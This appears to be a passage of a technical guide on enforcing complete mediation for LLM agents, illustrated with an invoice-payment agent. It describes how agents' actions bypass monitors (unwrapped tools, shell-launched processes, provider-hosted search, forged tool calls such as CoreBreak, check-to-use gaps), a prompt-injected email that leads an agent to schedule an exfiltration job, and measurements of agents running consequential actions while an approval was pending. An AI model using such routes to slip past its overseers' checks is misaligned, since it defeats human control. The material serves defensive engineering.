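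| Model response | The request it answers | Text, tool calls, usage counts, any reasoning the provider returns | Withheld reasoning; where the model got a value |
| In-process file tool | Operation, path, text to write | File contents, or success or failure | Who wrote the file earlier; which program will read it later |
| Shell command | Command text, working directory, environment | Printed output, exit code | What a script did; processes still running |
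| Network connection from a child process | Process, destination address and port | Connection result, volume and timing of traffic | Encrypted contents; the request that led to the connection |
| MCP tool call | Tool name, arguments, protocol version, client capabilities | Result type, content or error | Verified client identity; what a handle stands for; the server's other actions |
| MCP request that is not a tool call | Method, item requested, answers to a server's questions | Descriptions, documents, questions, notices, task results | Whether the text reached the model; what a user entered on an outside website |
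| Provider-hosted search | Whether search is on, any limits; often the query, afterwards | Citations or a list of results | Full text the model read; the provider's own network requests |
| Memory write | Note, session, time, any recorded sources | Confirmation, identifier of the note | Whether the note is true; sources the harness didn't record |
| Memory read | Search terms or identifier | Notes returned | Relevant notes left out; whether the model used the ones returned |
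| Sub-agent start | Task, tools, credentials, configuration | Identifier, final report | The clerk's authority, unless the harness passes it on; the sub-agent's own actions |
| Human approval | The request as displayed | Decision, approver's account, time | Whether the approver understood it; anything the display omitted |

### Where the fields run out

The model's reasoning is the clearest case of a field that may exist but not be readable. A provider may return the reasoning in full, summarize it, withhold it, or return an encrypted block that the harness stores and sends back on the next call. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI let deployers request encrypted reasoning with an optional readable summary. The deploying company can log an encrypted block and confirm that the harness returned it unchanged, but it can't check the contents. It can read a summary, but that is a different text from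 the reasoning. The withheld part is hidden state, so the company shouldn't list reasoning among the fields its mediator can read.

With provider-hosted search, the query and the citations, if the provider returns them, arrive in the model's response after the search has run. The company can therefore record the search but can't check it beforehand. It can still check the model request that permits search before that request leaves. It could turn search off whenever the input contains supplier data, or limit search to certain websites if the provider offers that setting.

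The results may also be partly unreadable. In 2025 Anthropic's search tool returned each result's title and address as ordinary text, but the page content as an encrypted block for the harness to send back later. A deployer could therefore see which pages the tool had found, but not the text the model received. Opening the address later may not recover that text, because the page might have changed or might serve different text to different visitors. Providers revise these interfaces often, so the company should run a search and save the complete response as evidence for this row.

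Shell commands are hard to link to the network connections they cause. The harness records `sh reconcile.sh` and the network settings record a connection to an unfamiliar address, but nothing in either record links the two. The company can log which process started which and trace the connection back to the command. This may fail if a process continues after its parent has ended, or if the command makes the connection through a service that was already running. The company then knows that the container sent data, but not which invoice or request was responsible.

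Approval has two crossings, one when the request is shown to the user and one when the answer comes back. A record of the answer alone is weak evidence of what the user approved. For example, a manager who approves "Pay Harrow Print €1,840" has approved an account number only if the screen showed one. MCP makes the record harder to complete because a server can send the user to an outside web page. The client gets the outcome by repeating its original call, and the gateway never receives what the user read or typed on that page.

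The sub-agent row depends on what the company decides to count. If the harness sends every sub-agent action through the same crossings as the main agent's, the table already covers those actions, and starting the sub-agent needs only one record. If the sub-agent runs as a separate program with its own model key, the company has to repeat all twelve rows for it. The record of the sub-agent's start should include the clerk's identity, for the reason Tallam gave about delegation chains.

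### One payment through several interfaces

Separate rows in an inventory can lead to the same effect. Suppose the company later gives the agent a browser to use the bank's website. The €1,840 payment to Harrow Print could then take several forms. As an API request, it has named fields for the payee, account and amount. As a shell command, it may be only the name of a script. On the website, it is a series of keystrokes and clicks, and the click that sends the money contains only a position on the screen. The website might also default to a same-day transfer with a fee, while the API defaults to a standard one.

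A check written for one form of an action doesn't work on another. Zhu and Wang therefore give each route a normalizer, a component that translates the action into a common description of its effect. The description identifies the sink and has ten fields, including the person or program responsible, the operation, the resource, the recipient, the quantity and the purpose. The normalizer must fill in defaults before the policy check, and it rejects an action if any field is missing. The policy receives only the common description, so the same effect gets the same decision whichever interface the agent uses.

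The agent's permission to act is narrower than the policy decision, because the system issues a ticket for only one effect through one route. When the agent uses the ticket, the system rechecks the action, the permission and the state of the resource. If the agent gets a ticket for the website and tries to use it at the command line, the system cancels the ticket and requires a new check. Otherwise the agent could get approval under one route's defaults and act under another's.

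Zhu and Wang call the versioned inventory of routes, checks and sinks a profile. Theirs covers 12 kinds of effect, each available through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script and MCP, which makes 60 routes. They represent the routes as a graph and require every path from an entry point to its sink to contain a checkpoint:

> For every listed route r and every path π from its entry to its sink, V(π) ∩ Cut ≠ ∅.

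V(π) is the set of points on the path and Cut is the set of checkpoints. In Zhu and Wang's example, all 60 routes share one checkpoint in a graph of 301 points. The verifier deletes the checkpoint and confirms that no entry can still reach its sink. Zhu and Wang introduced 24 faults, including five connections that bypassed the checkpoint, and the verifier rejected every one. In the notation used earlier, this test can establish that C lies within M\*, assuming the graph matches the real system. It can't find a path in P that is missing from the graph.

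They also ran 1,732 scenarios to find out what each protection contributes. A guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right result in 576, and a shared policy applied to translated effects did so in 1,440. The 292 that the shared policy got wrong involved a change of route after approval, a change in the resource before the action, or permitted steps that together disclosed confidential data. The full protocol gave the right result in all 1,732.

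Those figures show which protection is needed for which kind of case, but they don't measure a detection rate. Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios for the protocol, and their normalizers received requests already divided into fields. They have kept the code and traces private, so nobody else can rerun the tests.

Zhu and Wang's guarantee excludes any route missing from the profile. If a new route were found, they would issue a new version of the profile rather than reinterpret the old one. Because they don't try to work out the effects of arbitrary programs, shell access should either be limited to restricted operations with defined arguments or stay outside the profile. The invoice company would have to replace its shell tool with something like `reconcile(month)`, or declare the shell as a residual.

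### Ten hooks and a rule for everything else

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, drew up an inventory for agents that run continuously on their owners' computers. They were concerned with attacks that enter in one place and take effect much later in another. In their main example, an attacker sends an email that contains a tip about a daily health check and a web address. The agent summarizes the email into memory. Days later the owner asks for "that daily health-check", and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's web address.

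To stop this, a mediator has to track where the address came from. In a small trial, the prompt included a security warning with the stored note, but the model still produced a valid scheduling call with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 attempts. Maloyan and Namiot instead place hooks, points where the runtime calls the mediator's code, at ten kinds of operation. The first five hooks record where information came from, and the others control whether an action may proceed.

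1. H1: a message arrives from outside.
2. H2: the agent writes to memory.
3. H3: the agent retrieves something from memory.
4. H4: someone creates or changes a skill (stored instructions or code for a task), a plug-in or an MCP entry.
5. H5: the runtime loads one of those.
6. H6: the model constructs a tool call.
7. H7: the runtime is about to run a shell command on the host computer.
8. H8: the agent tries to write a file outside its temporary area.
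9. H9: the agent tries to create, change or remove a scheduled job.
10. H10: the agent tries to send a message or other network traffic.

Every kind of consequential action is assigned to exactly one of the deciding hooks, and the gate denies any kind that isn't on the list. The health-check job reaches H9 with a record that part of its content came from an untrusted email, so the gate refuses it unless the owner has approved that exact action. Approval to load a plug-in doesn't cover what the plug-in does later. If the plug-in writes a file or contacts a server, that has to pass H8 or H10 as a new action.

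Denying actions by default protects against an incomplete list of operations. For example, Maloyan and Namiot don't list starting a sub-agent. If a runtime submitted that as a new kind of action, the gate would refuse it until someone decided how to treat it. But if the agent launched the sub-agent with a shell command, H7 would handle it as a shell command, and the approver might not realize that it would start a second agent.

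The gate can refuse only what reaches it, so denial by default doesn't protect against a missing hook. Maloyan and Namiot therefore require an enclosing sandbox for effects that bypass all ten hooks, such as a system call made directly by a skill. Web search on a provider's servers would be outside both the hooks and the sandbox, although H10 could check the model request that permits it.

The published software connects only H1, H2, H3, H6 and H9, around the scheduling example, and uses stand-ins for parts of the agent's runtime. Its 42 tests cover the decision rules and confirm that the cited source code exists. Maloyan and Namiot leave measuring attacks against a complete deployment to a later study.

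### How the list goes out of date

An inventory describes the system on the day someone made it. Besides adding the tool its description mentions, a new plug-in may start a background process, store a credential, or register a scheduled job. Comparing tool names wouldn't reveal any of these, so the company has to repeat the search from the container after installing a plug-in.

Remote tools can change without the company installing anything. MCP servers can announce changes to their tool list, but only subscribed clients receive these notices. The current version of MCP also requires servers to specify how long a client may treat each tool list as fresh. If the payments server sets an hour, the harness may keep using an old list while the server already accepts calls to a new tool. The gateway can block those calls by refusing any tool name or method missing from the company's inventory.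 Servers should return their tools in a fixed order, so that today's list is easy to compare with the approved one. The comparison won't detect a change to a tool's code if its name and description stay the same.

A new protocol version can add crossings that an earlier inventory doesn't list. According to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the November 2025 version of MCP let servers supply icons, send users to an outside web page, and offer tools to the client's model when requesting text from it.

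An upgrade can also disable a check without causing an error. Suppose the gateway had a rule that inspected `elicitation/create` requests arriving from servers. Under the 2026-07-28 version, those requests travel inside replies, so the rule would keep running but match nothing. The company can't simply replace the rule, because old and new software will coexist for some time. MCP has deprecated sampling, roots and its logging feature, but they will work for at least another twelve months. Servers that follow an earlier version omit the field that marks a reply as complete or as a request for input, and clients must treat a reply without it as complete.

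A protocol version can lack a field that the versions before and after it have. The Model Context Protocol's list of changes since July includes the return of an optional metadata field to several messages, including the user's answer to a server's question. The July version had dropped the field by accident. A mediator that used it to link an answer with the rest of a request would have lost that link after upgrading to the July version, even though the messages still passed through the gateway.

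Zhu and Wang repeat their enrollment whenever a command, endpoint, script, MCP tool, normalizer, checkpoint or sink changes. Each ticket includes a fingerprint of the inventory, so an approval given under the old inventory stops working under the new one. In a simpler version, the invoice company could record the protocol version, tool list and container image with each inventory, and have the gateway refuse payments when any of them differs from the record. That would still miss changes on the model provider's servers. For those, the harness can list the permitted hosted tools in every model request, and someone at the company has to repeat the test search and compare the response with the saved one.

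## Choosing where to put the mediator

A mediator's position determines which crossings it covers and what it can read at each one. A mediator in the harness can read the payee and amount of the payment to Harrow Print, but it receives the reconciliation script only as a line of text. A mediator in the kernel receives the payment as encrypted bytes, but it also receives a separate request for every file the script opens and every connection it makes.

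The company can put the mediator in any of six positions. The first five are a library inside the agent's process, hooks that the harness calls, an MCP or model gateway, a proxy that all outgoing traffic must use, and the kernel. The sixth is to give the mediator the only copy of a service's credential, so that other routes to that service fail. The table shows what a mediator in each of the first five positions could read at the invoice agent's twelve crossings, some of which share a row.

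| Crossing | Library or harness hook | MCP or model gateway | Proxy for all outgoing traffic | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model request, model response | Full text, if the harness exposes it | Full text | Destination; full text if the proxy decrypts it | Address and port |
| In-process file tool | Path and contents | Nothing | Nothing | Path |
| Shell command | Command text | Nothing | Nothing until it uses the network | Each program and file it uses |
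| Network connection from a child process | Nothing | Nothing | Destination; contents if decrypted | Address and port |
| MCP tool call | Tool and arguments | Tool and arguments | Destination; contents if decrypted | Address and port |
| MCP request that is not a tool call | Full message, if it has a hook | Full message | Destination; contents if decrypted | Address and port |
| Provider-hosted search | The permission to search, in the model request | The same | The same, if decrypted | Nothing |
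| Memory write, memory read | Note and session | Nothing | Nothing | File path |
| Sub-agent start | Task, tools and configuration | Nothing until it sends a request | Nothing until it uses the network | The new process, if there is one |
| Human approval | Request and answer | Only questions sent through MCP | Nothing | Nothing |

### A library inside the agent's process

With a library, the developer wraps each tool function in code that runs the check and calls the original function only if the check allows the call. The check can use anything in the process's memory, including the clerk's identity and the conversation so far. The check adds almost no delay, because the request never leaves the process.

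However, nothing forces calls to go through the wrapper. It doesn't check tools the developer forgot to wrap, or anything a shell command does after it starts. The library also shares memory with the code it checks, so a malicious plug-in in the same process could alter the check. The library therefore fails Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof.

Moving the decision into a separate program protects the policy and its records from such a plug-in, but the wrapper still has to submit each action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) built such a program, called SoundGate. A 22-line Python wrapper submits the action, waits, and runs the tool only after SoundGate releases it. The decision takes about 290 nanoseconds, and the round trip from a Python program on the same machine takes about 53 microseconds. If SoundGate writes each decision to disk before answering, the typical delay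 rises to between 7 and 11 milliseconds, which is still negligible for a payment. According to Khan, finding every tool in a real codebase that needs a wrapper is a larger burden than the delay.

### Hooks in the harness

A hook placed just before the harness runs a tool covers every tool the harness runs, including tools added later. The developer therefore has fewer places to forget a check. The mediator can read the tool's name, its arguments and the session. But the company has to adapt the check to each harness it uses, and an update can move or remove a hook. The check may also depend on how the harness schedules its work.

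Khan tested the scheduling problem in six agent frameworks, which are libraries for building harnesses. Five can pause for a person's approval before an action, and in all five the pause stopped only the branch that needed approval. Suppose the model returns two calls in one turn, a payment that needs a manager's approval and an email telling Harrow Print that the money is on its way. The email goes out while the manager is still deciding, so refusing the payment can't stop the email. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, one of the frameworks. All 577 actions that could run in the same step as the pause did so. None of the 694 actions that came in later steps or depended on the approval ran early.

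Those tests used no language model, so Khan also measured how often models return the combination of calls that triggers the leak. On three tasks chosen to elicit it, GPT-4o returned that combination in 133 of 300 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26 and a DeepSeek model in none. In all 215 cases, the consequential action ran during the pause. With SoundGate checking each action, none of the 1,200 runs leaked.

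The 215 cases came from a test program that put the pause and the consequential action on parallel branches, so a leak was almost certain once a model returned the combination. They therefore don't estimate how often deployed agents leak. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that Khan didn't write, the models mostly acted one step at a time. None of the 71 turns containing an action that would need approval also contained a harmless lookup. However, GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 such turns, and approving one would not have held back the others. Newer models may behave differently.

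The frameworks had other faults. When LangGraph resumed after an approval, it repeated actions it had completed just before the pause. In all five Python frameworks, an action running on a separate thread could still take effect after the user cancelled the run. A hook that relies on the framework to pause or cancel work inherits these faults.

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches must do one of three things: make the other branches wait, let an action leak, or require separate permission for each action immediately before it takes effect. A hook can require this separate permission if it blocks the individual call instead of pausing the run.

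### An MCP or model gateway

The harness sends requests to a gateway because its settings give the gateway's address as that of the MCP server or the model provider. The gateway runs separately from the agent, which makes it harder to tamper with, and many agents can share it. It can read whole messages, but it doesn't have the clerk's identity or the reason for a call unless the harness sends them.

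*AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the company Tuskira. The agent sends a key and the name of a profile, and the profile determines which tools the agent may use. The gateway removes other tools from the list the agent receives. It also checks each call, so a call to an unlisted tool fails.

Two of the gateway's default settings need attention. Anyone who holds a key can choose any profile unless the key is tied to one. The demonstration setup also stores the text of model requests and responses, up to 1 MiB each, so an invoice company that left this on would accumulate copies of its invoices in the gateway's log.

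A gateway covers only the traffic sent to it. The harness starts a local MCP server as a child process and exchanges messages with it directly, so those messages bypass the gateway unless the company reroutes them. The gateway is also another service for the company to maintain, and an outage stops every payment because the harness must not act when it can't reach the gateway.

### Forced egress through a proxy

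Egress is the network traffic leaving the agent's environment. With forced egress, the container's only route out is through a proxy that acts as the mediator, so every outbound request passes through it, whichever program sent the request. This includes connections from child processes, which mediators placed in libraries, hooks or gateways miss.

Most of this traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read little more than the traffic's destination and volume. To read the contents, the proxy has to decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again, and programs in the container have to trust the proxy's certificate. AgentBouncer's proxy works this way and reads the method, address and body of web requests, but only the host and port of other connections.

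Reading the contents of network requests made a large difference in tests by Joos and Pradel, who compared AgentBouncer with AgentSentinel, a defense that monitors connections but can't read web addresses or request bodies. Across 100 network attacks, AgentSentinel classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32, and AgentBouncer in 2. In one attack, a script read a configuration file and sent its contents to an unrelated server. AgentBouncer usually allowed the script to read the file, which is harmless by itself, but blocked the transfer every time.

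Forced egress misses effects that stay inside the company's systems, such as a payment file written to the overnight folder. It also allows traffic to permitted destinations, so supplier data can still reach the model provider. A decrypting proxy could inspect the model request, but it would handle credentials and confidential documents in readable form, so the company would have to protect it accordingly.

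### System-call and kernel checks

AgentBouncer combines its proxy with checks on system calls. It uses seccomp, a Linux feature for filtering these calls, to make the kernel hold each one until AgentBouncer returns a decision. AgentBouncer reduces the call to an operation, a resource and an access mode, such as opening a particular file for writing. A language model then judges whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it. The model also receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it, which provide some of the context that a system call lacks.

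The number of calls is a serious problem. An average task produced about 28,000 decisions, and sending them all to the model one at a time would have taken more than 25 hours. A list of 60 standing permissions covered 97% of them, and stored decisions covered nearly all the rest, leaving about eight per task for the model. Supervision added 47 seconds (79%) and $0.0036 (38%) to each task.

AgentBouncer stopped about nine attacks in ten and let the agent keep working. Without attacks, the supervised agent completed 72.94% of its tasks and the unsupervised agent 71.47%. Only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed because of the supervision.

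A stricter check can make an agent much less useful. Joos and Pradel tried a version without the language model, which refused everything not on the list of permissions. It stopped all 340 attacks, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. Another defense used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge each tool call before it ran. It let through 11.47% of attacks, about the same share as AgentBouncer, but the agent completed just 1.18% of its tasks.

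Most of the 36 attacks that succeeded against AgentBouncer involved steps that aren't clearly malicious on their own. For example, 5 of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a shell's startup file succeeded. The mediator received the file's path but not the text being written, and Joos and Pradel suggest also giving it the text. They tested one agent against 17 categories of attack, so the success rates may differ for other agents or attacks.

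The tools also ran in a separate container from the harness and AgentBouncer, so a shell command could not alter either. The invoice company keeps its harness and shell in the same container, so it would have to separate them to get this protection.

### Credentials held only by the mediator

This position works by making other routes useless. Tuskira's gateway keeps the real credential for each service in an encrypted store and attaches it to a call only after allowing the call. If the invoice company did the same, a shell command might still connect to the payments service, but the service would reject its request. This protects the money even on routes that nobody listed, as long as the service requires the credential on those routes. The agent needs no credential for the overnight folder, so this position doesn't protect it.

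Any copy of the credential in the container lets the agent bypass the gateway. The agent also needs a key for the gateway itself, and anyone who steals that key can ask the gateway for whatever its profile allows.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes a way to limit the damage. It comes from Cloudflare, which sells network and access controls of this kind. Each task gets a credential that expires when the task ends and works only with a second key. The harness holds that key and never gives it to the model, so a stolen credential is useless by itself. An existing standard called DPoP can link the credential to the key, but its proof covers only a request's method and address, not the tool arguments, such as the amount of a payment.

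The company would need a service to issue these short-lived credentials. The harness would also have to keep its key where the shell can't read it, which is another reason to separate the harness from the shell. A mediator that holds every credential is also a more valuable target for attackers.

### When a developer forgets to wrap a tool

Khan ranks the ways of routing every action through the mediator, placing those that depend on the kernel above those that depend on developers.

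| Step | What enforces it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | Convention | Tools that the developer wrapped | Any tool the developer forgot |
| Program that scans the code for missing wrappers | Best-effort analysis | Direct calls to listed functions | Functions chosen while the program runs; code inside other people's packages |
| Isolated network with a route only to the gate | Kernel routing | All network traffic from the confined process | Files, messages between local programs, shared memory |
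| Kernel filter on outgoing connections | Kernel check on each connection or message | Traffic to any address except the gate's | The same three channels |
| Restrictions on files and local communication | Kernel check on each system call | File writes, local connections, shared memory | Any channel the company leaves unrestricted |

Suppose a developer adds a tool that emails payment notices to suppliers and forgets to wrap it. With wrappers alone, the system fails open, meaning the tool sends its emails unchecked. Nobody has a reason to notice, because the tool works normally. With an isolated network or a kernel filter, the system fails closed, so the tool's first connection fails with an error and the developer finds the mistake.

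Khan ran all five Python frameworks inside an isolated network. SoundGate worked as before, and the kernel refused an outside connection from an unwrapped tool. In a separate test of channels that don't use the network, an unwrapped tool with no restrictions could write a file, open a local connection and create shared memory. With a seccomp profile, it could do none of these but could still submit actions to the gate. Landlock, another Linux feature, allowed writes only to one working folder. The invoice company could use Landlock to protect the overnight folder.

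The network tests used scripted plans instead of a hosted model, so the agent needed no route to a provider, but the invoice agent does need one. A forgotten wrapper can still fail open at any destination the company permits besides the gate. For example, if the payment notices went out through a permitted mail service, the missing wrapper would again go unnoticed.

Khan recommends the kernel filter where the system supports it, the isolated network where the agent can work within it, and wrappers with a code scanner only where neither is available. The first two methods require Linux, and Khan did not test equivalents on other systems.

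### Coverage across eight designs

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) compares positions more systematically. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can reach its effect, and eight designs for controlling them. One has no controls. Three use a gateway. The first of these covers tool servers reached over the web, the second adds forced egress, and the third also routes local tool servers through the gateway. Another three place checks inside the agent, using the harness's own permission system, that system plus a gateway, or a policy engine in the agent's process. The last checks operations in the kernel.

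The three designs with checks inside the agent have identical results, so they share a column. "Blocked" means something other than the policy, such as a network filter, prevents the action. "Depends" means the result varies with the deployment.

| Path | Gateway | Gateway and forced egress | The same, plus local servers | Checks inside the agent | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool that changes only the harness's memory | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked | Missed |
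| 2. Direct file or network operation by the harness process | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| 3. Program that the harness starts | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| 4. Direct network connection | Missed | Blocked | Blocked | Missed | Checked |
| 5. Request through another local program | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| 6. Tool call over the web | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
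| 7. Tool call to a child process | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 8. Tool call over another local channel | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| 9. Tool that calls another tool server | Depends | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| 10. Sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| 11. Job given to a scheduler or background service | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |
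| 12. Process that outlives the call that started it | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| 13. Harness acting on model output without a tool call | Missed | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| 14. Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| 15. Request from a tool server to the harness | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |

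Of the 15 paths, a basic gateway reliably checks one, checks inside the agent cover five, and the kernel design covers 13. Only the kernel design covers paths 2, 5, 11, 12 and 15, and it checks a scheduled job only if the job later performs an operation that the kernel control monitors. The invoice agent's shell can use several of these paths. Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products and found that gateways were the largest group. They found only one policy control that works in the kernel.

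Most of the table comes from reasoning about the designs. To test the table, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions through real harnesses, with no language model involved. Before each run, they confirmed that the control denied an action it was supposed to deny. They then compared the control's decisions with what a separate sensor in the kernel recorded.

The 15 actions used only paths 2, 4, 6 and 7 of the 15 in the table. The runs agreed with the table for the gateway designs and the checks inside the agent, but they did not test the other 11 paths, which include every path with a "Depends" entry. Of the five paths that escape every design except the kernel one, the runs tested only path 2.

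Even on these four paths, Toyoda and colleagues found that a kernel control checked far fewer actions than its position allows. They tested ActPlane, which enforces policies through small programs loaded into the Linux kernel. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed all seven tool calls because it had no check installed at the operations those calls used, and it also missed one type of network message. ActPlane failed to load on two other kernel versions they tried.

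The control that combined harness permissions with a gateway checked those seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions. Adding ActPlane would have left only the network message unchecked, and forced egress blocked that message in a different run. Nobody ran all three together, but the results suggest that the combination would have stopped or checked all 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues also recommend combining harness checks with kernel monitoring.

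Parts of the table are open to dispute. Toyoda and colleagues say harness checks miss path 2, and they give the file tools of Claude Code, a coding agent, as an example. However, a hook can read and refuse a call to such a tool before it runs, though it can't check the file operation that follows. The table also lists some coverage of paths 9 and 14 for a gateway but none for the design that adds the same gateway to harness permissions, and it's hard to see why adding a check would remove coverage.

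The list of paths, which Toyoda and colleagues compiled with help from two AI models, also has no entry for tools that run on the model provider's servers. A product could therefore cover all 15 paths and still miss the invoice agent's web search. "Checked" also means only that the action passed a control, which may have had a bad policy.

### Pairing the harness with the network

Silverlock recommends enforcing policy in both the harness and the network. The harness can distinguish reading a record from changing it, and can limit the arguments to a tool call. The network layer restricts destinations for every program in the environment, including those that a shell command starts. The network's restrictions should still apply to an action that exploits a bug in the harness, and a mistake in the network settings should not give the agent a new tool. Neither layer covers what a remote MCP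 server does after it accepts a call, since that server has its own network access.

His main example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. At the start, the agent is allowed to contact the processor and open support cases with an outside vendor. Once it has fetched the confidential report, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes both permissions for the rest of the task. The harness withholds the report from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed the change. One ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The harness blocks the attempt, and the network blocks a direct connection to the same destination.

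A drawback of pairing the layers is that they have to share the task's policy and current state. If one component doesn't confirm a change, the report stays locked and the task stops. An error in the shared policy could also weaken both layers at once. Silverlock presents the example as an illustration and reports no measurements, so it doesn't establish how often the second layer would catch what the first missed.

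For the invoice agent, the payments credential should go in the gateway first, because this closes the most routes to the money for the least work. Forced egress could then limit the container's outbound network traffic to the gateway and the model provider, and a file restriction could make the overnight folder read-only for the agent. A harness hook could hold payments for approval and check use of the file tool and memory.

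The shell takes the most work to mediate. The company could run it under kernel checks like AgentBouncer's, but replacing it with a fixed operation such as `reconcile(month)` would probably take less work. None of the six positions covers web search, so it remains a residual unless the company turns it off.

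## Making sure the action that runs is the one that was checked

Once the gateway holds the only payments credential, it checks every payment call the agent makes, but the company can still lose money through a call that passed the check. An attacker might submit a call the model never produced. The account number might change after the gateway approves it, or the payments service might parse the message differently from the gateway. The approval might lapse before the money moves, or the gateway might send one approved payment twice. In each case the gateway's log shows a check for every call, so the claim of complete mediation looks true.

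To rule out these failures, the company has to bind each tool call to a real model turn. It also has to make each decision valid only for the exact arguments that were checked, under current authority, and for a single execution.

### A tool call without a model turn

A harness should run a tool only in response to a call the model returned. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of Stealth, told the Black Hat security conference that agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel did not verify that the call came from the model. They call the pattern CoreBreak. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the software accepted data shaped like a model's tool call as enough authority to run the tool. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so standing instructions and content filters had no effect.

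Amazon's case involved Bedrock AgentCore, a hosted service that runs customers' agents. According to AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a user with a valid login could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the service could run that tool without calling the model. The user could reach only the tools configured for that agent. AWS now rejects such messages before they reach the agent's loop and says the flaw affected the service only before July 31.

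Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents, lets a developer require a person's confirmation before a sensitive tool runs. An attacker who could insert events into the session history could forge the confirmation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the library didn't verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Version 2.5.0 added these checks in July. It also stopped accepting tool calls inside user-written messages, which an optional mode for resuming interrupted runs had allowed.

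Vercel's packages connect two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, to tools outside their sandboxes through a relay. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, the Codex relay trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Malicious code already running in the sandbox, perhaps from a software package the agent had installed, could therefore call the outside tools, including ones that look up secrets. The attack required Linux and an active session with at least one outside tool. Vercel's software now creates a short-lived, one-time authorization when it observes the model's call, and the relay accepts a request only if it matches that authorization's tool and input. NVD describes the same fix for OpenCode.

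The published severity scores reflect these different conditions. Google's flaw scored 9.3 out of 10, Amazon's 8.6 and Vercel's 6.3. As of early August, none of the advisories addressed whether anyone had used the flaws against a live system.

A related path remained open in Strands, an open-source library from AWS. The Hacker News found that Strands still skipped the model if the latest message already contained a tool call. Ingber and Ivgi say that AgentCore's harness is built on Strands. AWS responded with documented guidance that developers should build the message history from their own application and not from input that a caller can shape. A company that uses Strands should therefore state in its claim that it assumes callers cannot shape the message history, and test that assumption.

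If an attacker forged a call in the invoice company's harness, the gateway would still refuse a €50,000 payment, because it enforces the ceiling itself. But it would allow a €1,840 payment to an approved payee, and the payment would appear in the log as the agent's. To prevent this, the harness could register each call as it arrives from the model provider, in a store that neither callers nor the shell can write to. The harness would then issue a one-time authorization for that call, and the gateway would refuse any call without one.

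Approvals need similar protection if they leave the harness and come back, for example through a manager's browser. Vercel's AI SDK 7 offers an optional secret-key signature for this and checks the tool's input again before work resumes.

A payment call can really come from the model and still be one that nobody wanted, because a dishonest supplier's invoice can lead the model to make it. CXI, the system described in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), therefore treats everything the model returns as a proposal that needs authority from another source.

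### Check-to-use gaps in operating systems

A check-to-use gap is the interval between a program's check and the action that relies on it. If something relevant changes during that interval, the action that runs is not the one that was checked. Security researchers encountered this problem when they added mediators to existing operating systems.

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes lessons from building Janus, a sandbox that intercepted programs' system calls. Janus paused the program, sent the details of the call to a separate decision program, and let the kernel run the call if the decision program approved it. Because the check and the action happened in different places, something could change after the check and before the action.

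Janus also kept its own record of the system's state, which could become inaccurate. It recorded the type of each network connection when a program created it. A program could later reassign the connection's number to a connection of another type, and Janus would apply the rule for the old type. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people reviewed it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite years later. Garfinkel and colleagues fixed it by querying the kernel for the type each time.

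Janus also sometimes worked out a different full name for a file than the kernel did. A name such as `../foo` refers to different files depending on the program's current directory, and two programs can have different root directories. The solution was to have the kernel resolve the name on behalf of the monitored program.

A few years later, Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* examined mediators that ran inside the kernel and appeared to meet Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. But a system call often passes only an argument's location in the program's memory. The mediator copied the argument from there, and the kernel later copied it again. Another part of the same program could change the argument between the two copies.

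Watson inspected 23 mediators in one toolkit and found at least one vulnerability of this sort in 16 of them. Some of the mediators only recorded events, and the same gap let a program run one command while the log showed another. Simple values that the mediator and the kernel read from a single shared copy didn't have this weakness. Watson concluded that the designs needed rethinking. One of the mediators Watson attacked had been included in the OpenBSD operating system, whose developers later counted only one success for it, a sandbox for part of the system's remote-login software.

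Anyone relying on a mediator that holds system calls, such as AgentBouncer, should ask whether the kernel acts on the same copy of each argument that the mediator read.

### Longer gaps between an agent's tool calls

In an agent, the gap between a check and the action that relies on it can last for seconds or minutes, because the model may check and act in separate tool calls. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes three ways to reduce the risk. The first rewrites the prompt so that the agent is less likely to plan a separate check and action. The second uses a language model to examine every ordered pair of available tools and mark the pairs that could form a vulnerable sequence. The third replaces such a sequence with one combined tool when it comes up.

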